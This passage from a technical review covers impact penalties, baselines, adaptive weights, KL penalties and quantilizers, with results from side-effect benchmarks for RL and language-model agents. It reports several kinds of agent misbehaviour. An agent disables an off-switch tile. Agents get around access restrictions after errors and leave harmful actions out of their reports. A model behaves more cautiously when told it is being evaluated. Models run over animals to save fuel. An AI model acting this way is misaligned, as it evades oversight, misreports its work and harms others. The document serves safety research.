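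Lindner and colleagues object that lowering λ in fixed steps can skip the useful range. For example, a careful route might earn 0.98 with an impact of 0.2, while a route through the vase earns 1.44 with an impact of 0.3.

| λ | Standing still | Careful route | Through the vase | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.06 | Stands still |
| 4.8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | Takes the careful route |
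| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 | Breaks the vase |

Only weights between 4.6 and 4.9 produce the careful route. A designer who lowers λ by 1 at a time goes straight from a useless robot to a destructive one. Smaller steps would help here, but the designer doesn't know beforehand how small they need to be. Overshooting does little harm in a simulator, but it may do a lot of damage with a real robot.

### Choosing the weight with a hidden score

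Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight by grid search: they tried each of eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on the performance score hidden from the agent.

This is a fair way to compare baselines and deviation measures, since each gets its best weight from the list. But it doesn't show how to choose λ in practice. A designer who could write down such a score for a real environment could use it as the reward and wouldn't need an impact penalty. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists, but not that a designer could find it without the score. The weights on the list were also far apart, each roughly three times the one before. In the example above, the list would have included 3 and 10 but missed the useful range between them.

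A designer could instead tune λ on known side effects in a simulator and hope that the same weight prevents unknown ones. That works only if the agent wouldn't gain much more reward per unit of impact from the unknown side effects than from the known ones.

### Ranking the objectives

Another option is to avoid weighting side effects against task reward. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) ranks the assigned task first and avoiding side effects second. The designer sets a *slack*, the largest loss of expected task reward that the agent may accept to reduce side effects.

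In the original door example, the route through the vase was worth 6.56 and the detour 5.31. With a slack of 1.5, the robot may choose any policy worth at least 5.06, and it picks the one with the fewest side effects, so it takes the detour. With a slack of 1, the minimum rises to 5.56, which rules out the detour, and the robot breaks the vase. The side effect score for a broken vase could be 3 or 300 without changing either result, as long as it is higher than the score for the detour. The designer only has to decide how much worse the robot may do at the task, which is often a familiar kind of decision, such as how late a delivery may be.

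In Saisubramanian and colleagues' approach, the agent learns a penalty function from human feedback or its own exploration after deployment, so the designer doesn't have to list the side effects in advance. They report that this reduced side effects, but that different kinds of feedback biased what the agent identified as a side effect in different ways. A shorter paper on the same approach, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), reports tests in three domains. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the ranking with slack to several agents whose side effects depend on one another. In two domains, agents that coordinated did better than agents that didn't.

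Slack limits how much task reward the robot will give up to avoid a side effect, however harmful the side effect is. Suppose the slack is 1.5. If avoiding a side effect would reduce task reward by 1.6, the robot causes it, whether it is a scratch on the floor or an injury. If avoiding a scratch would reduce task reward by 1.4, the robot uses nearly all its slack to avoid it. A penalty weight would let the robot accept the scratch and avoid the injury, provided the deviation measure rated the injury as much worse.

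The designer could also rank safety strictly above the task. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that maximize one reward and then use a second to choose among the policies that are best for the first. They proved that the algorithms converge to such policies and used them to impose safety constraints. But if the first objective is to have as little impact as possible, an agent with no slack would stand still, as it would under a hard constraint in the omelette example. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that strict rankings suit only objectives that can't be traded off against each other, which may be uncommon in practice. It mentions keeping an AI system inside a sandbox as a possible use, and a strict ranking makes more sense there than in the omelette example.

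### Deriving the weight from a goal revealed later

These methods leave open what the right trade-off is. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives one from uncertainty about the goal. In its model, a person knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only how likely each possible reward function is. At some later step, the person reveals the true one, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. Before that step, the agent is like an Uber driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

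Before the goal is revealed, the agent has two reasons to prefer one state to another. It earns reward there, and it may still be there when it learns what the person wants. Suppose the person reveals the goal with probability *p* at each step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove that the agent then does best by maximizing

$$\bar R(s_t) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}_t) - V^*_R(s_t)\right]$$

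with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could obtain from state *s* if *R* turned out to be the true one. The state $s^{\varnothing}_t$ is where a baseline policy would have led by that step. The formula has the form of an impact penalty, with $p/(1-p)$ in the place of λ.

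Suppose breaking a vase lowers the average value of the possible goals by 2 at every later step, and γ is 0.9.

| Chance of learning the goal at each step | Average wait | Weight | Total discounted penalty for the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 3.64 |

If breaking the vase immediately gains 0.5 in average reward, the robot breaks it when it expects to wait 100 steps for correction and spares it when it expects to wait ten. The robot is less careful when the wait is long because most of the reward that counts then comes before the correction, so it should concentrate on its best current guess.

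That reasoning depends on how good the guess is. In the model, $\bar R$ accounts for the chance that the person cares about the vase. If the designer uses the written task reward, which ignores the vase, a long wait gives the robot a bad reason to break it.

The result explains the weight better than it explains the rest of AUP. The baseline term in the formula doesn't depend on what the agent does, so changing the baseline policy doesn't change the best behaviour. The formula also has no absolute value, so the agent benefits from becoming more capable. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did not derive any existing method as a solution to their problem, and they call the choice of baseline, and of which changes to count, "more of an art than a science".

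The model also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect when it is corrected. A real agent might disable its off-switch or move out of reach, and the paper warns that in such environments it may be a bad idea for the agent to maximize its own abilities.

They tested AUP against an agent with no penalty in two of the earlier gridworlds, revealing the goal at step 10. Across 1,000 random goals, AUP outscored the other agent on 78% in Options, the crate-pushing test, but only 49% in Damage, the test with the pacing person. They didn't know why the results differed. When the revealed goal was to reach the target without the side effect, AUP scored 472 and 495 points higher. When they reversed that goal, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points lower, so it had kept most of its ability to pursue either one. These results support the idea of keeping options open, but they don't test the formula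 for the weight, because the goal always arrived at the same step and λ was fixed at 0.01.

### Adjusting the weight during use

The designer can also let λ change while the agent works. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati replace AUP's auxiliary Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty, and someone or something then reports a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1. The weight for the next step is

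$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where α is the target for the average loss and η sets how quickly λ changes. With both at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. One violation therefore cancels nine clean steps, and λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Each violation above the target rate leaves λ a little higher, so the average loss can stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. But once λ reaches a safe threshold $\bar\lambda$, the agent always takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, and λ stops rising. After steps 0 to *t*, the average loss is therefore at most

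$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

The proof requires a harmless baseline action in every state and an accurate report of the loss after every step. The overseers must also give each of the other actions at least one score that differs from the baseline action's. Situations don't have to be random or resemble past ones.

With a target of 0.1 and a safe threshold of 1, the formula gives:

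| Steps | Initial λ | η | Guaranteed average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the guarantee is more than twice the target. Starting at the safe threshold removes most of the excess, which strengthens the case for starting high. A larger η also helps, but λ then jumps by 0.9 after each violation.

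Poor overseers weaken the guarantee. If they give a harmful action nearly the same scores as the baseline action, only a very large λ can stop it. With a safe threshold of 10, the bound for 100 steps in the first row would be 1.11, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Late reports matter less. If each loss arrives up to ten steps late, the bound in the first row rises by 0.1. Unlike random errors, a consistent bias in the reports doesn't average out over time.

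Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for the player, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with η at 0.1 and λ starting at 0. These are the averages for the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*:

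| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target 0.05 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target 0.10 | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target 0.15 | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

At a target of 0.10, the agent committed about half as many violations as it did without a penalty, and its reward fell by less than the variation between runs. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% but also reduced reward from 435 to 332.

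The games made the method's assumptions easy to satisfy. The baseline action was the one with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline action was harmless by definition. Sonnet 4.5 also supplied the violation counts, whereas in most real settings no one has a reliable count after every step. The agent could have avoided every violation by always choosing the action with the lowest count, so the method helped by recovering some of the reward that such caution gives up.

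Overman and Bayati also compared the rule with a fixed weight in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm than an AUP agent with λ fixed at 0.2 (61 against 88). In winter it did more harm (55 against 19), but visited 36 squares to the fixed-weight agent's 19. They consider the extra winter harm acceptable in exchange for more exploration. Across the two seasons, though, the adjustable agent did slightly more harm in total, because its target limited how often it harmed wildlife, regardless of how many animals were on each square.

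A more basic limitation is that λ keeps falling until something goes wrong. This is acceptable for small, frequent violations that people can correct. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, where even the first violation may be unacceptable.

### When the wanted effect is large

A weight high enough to prevent harm may also prevent large effects that people want. Amodei and colleagues meant the penalty to make an agent prefer low-impact ways of reaching its goal, not to stop it having any impact, but some goals can't be reached in a low-impact way. Armstrong and Levinstein treat keeping the AI's impact high enough for useful work as the second main challenge for their approach, after defining impact.

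A single weight λ lets the agent cause an effect only if the reward per unit of impact exceeds λ. Suppose curing a disease earns a reward of 100 and has an impact of 40, while an unsafe shortcut in the laboratory earns 1 and has an impact of 0.3. The cure earns 2.5 per unit of impact and the shortcut about 3.3, so any λ high enough to stop the shortcut also stops the cure. Doubling the reward for the cure would solve this case, but it would also make other harmful shortcuts to the cure more attractive.

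Improvements that nobody asked for earn no task reward, so a penalty on all change discourages them at any λ above 0. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant controller that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

Armstrong and Levinstein answer that designers often know much more clearly which large effect they want than which harms they fear, so they can exempt the wanted effect from the penalty. In the laboratory example, the designer would stop counting the patients' recovery as impact and could then set λ high enough to block the shortcut. This seems better than searching for a better weight, but whether it works depends on how far the wanted effect spreads. The further consequences of one patient's recovery may be too small to affect the penalty much, but if millions recover, they go back to work, move house and have children, and the designer would have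 to exempt those changes too.

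## Testing whether a penalty prevents side effects

After choosing a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight, a designer still has to test how the agent behaves. A low penalty isn't enough evidence that the agent avoids side effects, because an agent can keep its penalty low by doing harm. For example, one agent rescued a vase and then let it break to match the baseline. The tester therefore needs a second score that the agent doesn't receive.

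### The hidden score

*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of nine small test environments. Each has a reward function, which the agent maximizes, and a hidden performance function, which measures whether the agent reaches its objective safely. In the side effects environment, a forerunner of Box, two leading deep reinforcement learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow DQN, both took irreversible actions. This is unsurprising, because neither was designed to avoid side effects.

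In the off-switch environment, the agent can take a direct route across a tile that stops it half the time, or a longer route where it can press a button that disables the tile. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. If a tester had added a penalty to Rainbow and then seen it leave the button alone, this would not have shown that the penalty worked, because Rainbow already behaved that way without one. A test therefore needs a run of the same agent without the penalty.

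### SafeLife and a world without the agent

Very little moves in most gridworlds, so a tester can often see the damage in the final state. This is harder in SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019. Its levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies according to its neighbours, so one disturbed cell can set off changes that continue after the agent has left. SafeLife scores side effects by comparing the board with how it would have developed without the agent, which is close to an inaction baseline. This requires a simulator that can run the same level with and without the agent, which a tester usually has but the designer of a household robot doesn't.

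*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife. AUP had worked with five auxiliary rewards in the earlier gridworlds, but in SafeLife one was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, though performance fell modestly.

The SafeLife result is better evidence for a baseline penalty than the gridworld results. SafeLife's levels are larger and vary randomly. Its hidden score counts changes to the board, whereas AUP measures changes in what the agent can achieve, so an agent can't score well just because it was trained on the same measure used to test it. But SafeLife is still a simulation with simple rules, and the result is from 2020.

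### What language models will pay to avoid harm

Newer tests use language models that control software or simulated machines, and most measure side effects without applying a baseline penalty. The MACHIAVELLI experiment is an exception, since it compared each action with a baseline action.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) had nine language models each run a farm with two tractors. The model chooses which corn to collect, and an autopilot drives. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model gets three options: drive over the animal, which uses no extra fuel; swerve, which uses a little (usually 2 units); or leave the pasture, which uses more. The instructions don't mention the animals, and each tractor has more than enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

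The pasture also contains rocks and hay bales, which help the tester interpret the results. Hitting a rock costs 10 fuel, so a model that avoids rocks has understood the controls. Flattening a hay bale is free, so a model that avoids bales as well as animals may just be cautious about hitting things. All nine models avoided at least 99% of rocks. These are the results for six of them, over 30 shifts each:

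| Model | Animals driven over, per encounter | Hay bales driven over, per encounter | Animals killed per shift | Own crops delivered, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 5.4 | 5.3 |

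Terra killed the fewest animals and delivered the largest share of its crops, so a good harvest did not require killing animals. Sonnet 5's 1.2 deaths per shift look fairly low, but it delivered only about half its crops and met far fewer animals than Terra. The death rate per encounter accounts for the difference in encounters, but repeat encounters can distort it. An animal that a model spares can block the tractor again, and such repeats made up 70% of Terra's encounters. When Brazilek and colleagues counted only the first meeting with each animal, no model's rate changed by more than 5.5 percentage points.

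These rates come from instructions that told the models they would be scored partly on their morality, without defining it. When Brazilek and colleagues removed that criterion, the six reasoning models with comparable runs drove over between 85% and 100% of the animals. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor works, with no mention of animals, also raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini's from about 4% to 39%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect on Gemini.

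A tester who adds a penalty to a model's instructions needs to keep the rest of the text the same. The penalty may also hint at what the tester is measuring. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 19% to 10%, and when they told it that the treatment of animals was part of the score, the rate fell to 0.6%. It is hard to keep a model from guessing what is being scored, although the models' reasoning gave no sign that the more merciful ones had guessed it here.

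Varying how much extra fuel a detour takes comes close to measuring the weight a model gives to harm. If an agent maximized task reward minus λ times impact, and every dead animal counted equally, it would swerve whenever the detour reduced its task reward by less than the penalty and drive on whenever the reduction was larger. Sonnet 5 was less consistent, driving over 17% of animals when swerving took 1 extra unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8. Some models also killed animals when the detour took no extra fuel, which an agent with any positive penalty for the death would avoid.

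HarvestBench does not test impact penalties, and it would miss some of their known failures if it did. Each animal dies as an immediate result of one decision, so there are no delayed effects. Nothing else in the pasture threatens the animals, so an agent has no harmful process to interfere with. The harm is also hard to overlook, because the program displays the animal's name and the price. The models could also take corn from a neighbour's field, where no prompt interrupted them to offer an alternative at a stated price. The morality criterion made no significant difference to how much corn they took.

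### A penalty announced in the instructions

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty in a simulated software company. Two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns, and she is supposed to ask a reviewer for it, but the reviewer stops responding. Bob has permission to edit his own file, so he can bypass the review by making the change for her, which the paper calls a favour.

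In some tasks, called traps, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team. For example, Alice may need a page limit of 1,000 where the shared limit is 100. Bob could raise the shared limit, but that would change it for every service that uses it. Adding a separate limit for Alice completes her task and keeps the other services working. Every trap has a safe alternative like this. Each trap is also paired with a matched task that lacks the dependency, so the obvious change is harmless there.

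To find out whether a favour caused harm, the evaluator undoes only that favour and reruns the absent team's tests. If the tests now pass, the favour caused the harm. This resembles an inaction baseline for a single action, except that everything else in the final state stays as it is. It takes little work because nobody has to simulate the rest of the day without Bob's edit. But it could miss harm with two sufficient causes, such as two edits that each break the same service, because undoing either one leaves the service broken.

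For the penalty experiment, Choudhury and colleagues tested one model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 trap tasks per condition. The agents normally earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. In the penalty condition, they also lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team, and they saw a record of past penalties before each task. In two other conditions, the agents received reports of the damage but lost no points. The raw report listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and the causal report also identified the item in the file.

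The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful favours | Share of favours that did harm | Alice's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Raw report | 165 | 42 | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Causal report | 174 | 36 | 20.7% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Part of the reduction came from Bob helping less, and in one matched example Bob stopped making a change that had been safe. But the number of safe favours also rose, from 87 to 107. Causal reports left Alice with more completed tasks. They allowed slightly more harmful favours than the penalty, but a smaller share of favours did harm, so a tester who used only one of these measures would choose a different method depending on which one it was.

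It is unclear how much of the improvement came from losing points, because the penalty record also reminded the agents that their edits could break other services. The reports had much of the same effect without a deduction. Adding a condition with the record but no loss of points would help separate the effect of the deduction from that of the reminder.

The experiment provides even less evidence about penalties measured against a baseline. Choudhury and colleagues didn't train the model with the penalty, and the penalty covered a fixed set of tests that people had already written for the absent teams, so it was closer to subtracting reward for breaking the vase than to a general measure of impact. The rule also deducted points for any failed test, whoever caused the failure. That was harmless here because the absent teams did nothing, but in a live company it could lead the model to interfere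 with other people's work.

Separate experiments on a mixture of traps and twins show why task success has to be reported alongside damage. Favours disappeared under an instruction to make only the changes that an agent's own task required, but Alice then completed none of her tasks. Favours also disappeared when the reviewer stayed available throughout, and Alice completed 93% of her tasks. Both conditions would get a perfect score if only harmful favours were measured.

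### Training agents to use tools safely

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models in EffectWorld, a simulated office with tools for email, calendars and task lists. Each tool has a label that records whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. A checking program replays the agent's tool calls from a fresh copy of the starting state. The agent fails if it changes anything outside the goal, takes an irreversible action without the user's confirmation, repeats a change that should happen once, or changes something it hasn't read.

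This is a version of the database comparison described earlier. The replay includes only the agent's calls, so the agent caused any difference from the starting state. The starting-state and inaction baselines therefore give the same result, and a designer can't use EffectWorld to choose between them.

The model Qwen3-4B was trained on examples of correct behaviour, with no impact penalty. Before training, it changed unrelated data in 10% of ordinary office tasks and took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training, it completed 99% of these tasks, up from 53%. On a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of task, training a version on cleaned-up data reduced safety violations from 0.15 to 0.004 per task.

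Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the model tools for an online shop, which it had not seen in training. The irreversible actions in the shop are paying, cancelling an order and requesting a refund.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Irreversible actions without confirmation, in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Also trained to decline when the needed tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
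| Also trained to decline when the available tools don't fit | 73.9% | 64 |
| Trained on correct examples, then on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

The first round of training improved the completion rate but more than tripled the number of unconfirmed actions. The completion rate includes the safety rules, so a task with an unconfirmed payment counts as a failure, but the rate still rose because the model got better at other tasks. On purchase tasks, success fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the version.

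Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had tied its habit of asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools. Describing each tool's effect in its description and renaming some of the office tools during training only reduced the number of unconfirmed actions from 24 to 19. A penalty learned in one environment could fail in the same way, though this experiment didn't test a penalty. It does show that a safety result from familiar tools may be weak evidence of safety with new ones.

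Another model had a perfect safety record because it did almost nothing. After training that included declining when a tool was missing, Falcon3-3B committed no recorded safety violations in the shop, but it made only 0.01 calls per task, compared with 6.20 for the version without that training. It still completed 17% of the tasks, probably because the right response to some of them is to do nothing. Inaction can score above zero, so a tester has to measure its score.

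### Side effects that follow an error

Agents may also behave well until something goes wrong. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or fetching a web page, and simulated ordinary errors: a missing file, a denied permission, or a website that blocks further requests. No one was attacking the agents or asking for anything harmful. They also ran the same tasks without the errors.

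The agent showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 (65%) of 2,000 runs with an error. Examples included searching through unrelated private files, getting around access restrictions and emailing strangers. The count includes actions that the agent planned or attempted without success. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same classification method found three behaviours of any severity, only one of which was above low.

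The contrast suggests that the errors, not the tasks themselves, triggered most of the unsafe behaviour. The comparison probably overstates this somewhat, because it leaves out error-free runs in which the agent still failed. Language models classified the behaviour. They agreed with human experts on its type in 96.5% of the cases checked, but a model from another company agreed only 82% of the time on whether a run contained any unsafe behaviour.

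The agents left about half of the more serious behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Even when they had carried out such a behaviour successfully, they left it out 41% of the time. A tester therefore can't rely on an agent's own account to measure damage.

Many of these harms would also not show up in a before-and-after comparison of stored data. In one trial run, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One of the files contained a well-known AI safety benchmark with questions about biological weapons. The model's provider blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

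Jha and colleagues considered stopping agents that take unusually many steps, since runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average. In a preliminary analysis, this prevented some of the unsafe behaviour but also a lot of useful work. A penalty weight that is too high has a similar effect, though they did not try an impact penalty.

Developers record similar behaviour in their own models. According to Jha and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, lists a wide range of harmful and deceptive actions, which Anthropic loosely describes as attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means. Testers can use such a list to choose which harms to include, but to judge a penalty they also need to know how often those harms occur with and without it.

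### A procedure for testing a penalty

A test of a baseline penalty should include at least one side effect that the agent has a reason to cause, a process that it should leave alone, and a harm that appears only later. For example, a robot could carry a box across a room with a vase on the shortest route. A colleague comes in and moves a chair, and the robot should not interfere. The robot can also save time by pushing a curtain against a heater, but the curtain catches fire ten steps later. The simulation has to continue after the robot delivers the box, or the fire may never appear.

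The tester runs the same agent with and without the penalty, and also runs an agent that only takes the no-op. All three face the same rooms and the same random events. Suppose 100 runs of each version give these invented results:

| Agent | Boxes delivered | Vases broken | Colleague obstructed | Curtains burnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty | 98 | 90 | 2 | 60 |
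| Starting-state baseline | 91 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | 95 | 4 | 2 | 61 |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | 93 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Any baseline, with λ far too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The run without a penalty shows that the agent has an incentive to disturb the vase and the curtain. If that agent had broken only two vases, a penalized agent that broke none would be weak evidence that the penalty works. The Sushi and Vase environments have this limitation.

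The no-op run shows what happens if the agent does nothing. Here it causes no damage, so the absence of damage in the last row is informative only alongside the deliveries column. If the agent were driving a moving car, the no-op run would end in a crash, and the tester would learn that inaction is a bad baseline before training an agent with it.

If the test left out the colleague, the starting-state baseline would look almost as good as the stepwise baseline with rollouts, and if it left out the heater, the rollouts would show no benefit. Adding up the three kinds of damage would hide both failures, because the starting-state baseline and the stepwise baseline without rollouts have similar totals (77 and 67 incidents) for different reasons.

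The tester should also choose λ in one set of rooms and report results from another, to avoid setting the penalty with the same hidden scores used to evaluate it. The second set should contain new objects as well as new layouts, since Qwen3-4B's good record with office tools didn't carry over to the shop.

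## Penalising departure from a trusted policy

The penalties described so far compare two states of the world. A designer can instead compare two policies, and penalise the agent for actions that a trusted policy would rarely choose. Amodei and colleagues moved towards this idea when they suggested replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy known to have few side effects.

In the room with the vase, the trusted policy might be an old controller that nearly always takes the detour. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the old controller and the new policy assign to each action, so nobody has to list the vase as a feature or simulate the room without the robot. But the penalty contains no information about what an action does, which causes many of its weaknesses.

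### How a KL penalty treats rare actions

The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the new policy π and the trusted policy $\pi_0$ choose action *a* with probabilities π(*a*) and $\pi_0(a)$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the policies are identical and infinite when π takes an action that $\pi_0$ never takes. A policy of always doing nothing can't serve as the trusted policy here, because it gives every other action a probability of 0.

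The measure is not symmetric. If the trusted policy stops to check a doorway half the time and the new policy never does, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If the new policy always does something that the trusted policy does one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. A KL penalty is therefore much better at discouraging strange new actions than at preserving precautions that the trusted policy takes only some of the time.

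For a single choice in which action *a* earns *r*(*a*), the agent maximizes the expected reward minus λ times the divergence. Putting both terms under one logarithm gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}$$

The products $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$ don't add up to 1, so let *Z* be their sum and define

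$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The objective is then $\lambda \ln Z - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The agent can't affect the first term, so it does best by making the divergence 0, which means following π\*. So the best policy multiplies each trusted probability by $e^{r(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results.

Suppose the trusted policy takes a harmful action with probability 0.001, and the action earns 5 more than every alternative.

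| λ | Multiplier, $e^{5/\lambda}$ | New probability of the harmful action | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 0.96 | 6.4 |

Halving λ or doubling the reward advantage doubles the exponent, which squares the multiplier. A weight that looks fairly safe can therefore be close to one that makes the harm almost certain. A designer who chose λ = 1 because no known shortcut earned more than 5 would have little protection against an unknown shortcut that earned 10.

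### Quantilizers

One way to remove this sensitivity is to use the reward only to rank actions. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which sorts actions by reward and picks at random from the top share *q* of what the trusted policy would do (the top tenth if *q* = 0.1).

A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted policy does. If *h*(*a*) is the harm from an action and is never negative, the expected harm is therefore limited to

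$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,h(a)$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work. With *q* = 0.1, the harmful action in the table would have a probability of at most 0.01, whether it earned 5 or 500 more than the alternatives. No other method that keeps to the same limit earns more of the written reward.

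Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a part the designer left out. If the omitted part can only lower performance, and lowers the trusted policy's by at most *k* on average, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its average written reward minus *k*/*q*. Lowering *q* can raise the written reward, but it also raises the possible loss, so the guarantee eventually falls. Suppose *k* is 0.2, and the trusted policy's written reward averages 5 overall, 8 in its best tenth and 9 in its best hundredth. The guarantee is then 4.8 for copying the trusted policy, 6 for sampling from its best tenth (*q* = 0.1), and −11 for sampling from its best hundredth (*q* = 0.01).

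The guarantee disappears if the omitted part can also be very positive. The trusted policy might then have large hidden harms that are balanced by large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could lose the benefits while keeping the harms. Only exact imitation of the trusted policy still has a guarantee in that case.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor written rewards. In one, a jointed robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real goal was to move without falling. The quantilizers copied the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the written reward. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where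 the theoretical guarantee applied.

MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices are a problem for quantilizers. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each of five steps can make a harmful sequence up to 10⁵ times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. Carey avoids this by treating a whole policy as one choice, but whole policies are much harder to sample than single actions.

MIRI also points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its job to a reward maximizer if the trusted policy would rarely do so. This partly protects against the subagent loophole in attainable utility preservation, because building a subagent is an unusual action. The protection would be weaker for a software agent whose trusted policy often starts other programs.

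### Similar actions with different effects

Two policies can choose almost the same actions and still have very different results. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge for 100 steps. The old policy steps off the edge with probability 0.001 at each step, and the new policy with probability 0.01. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.014, but the chance of falling at some point rises from 10% to 63%.

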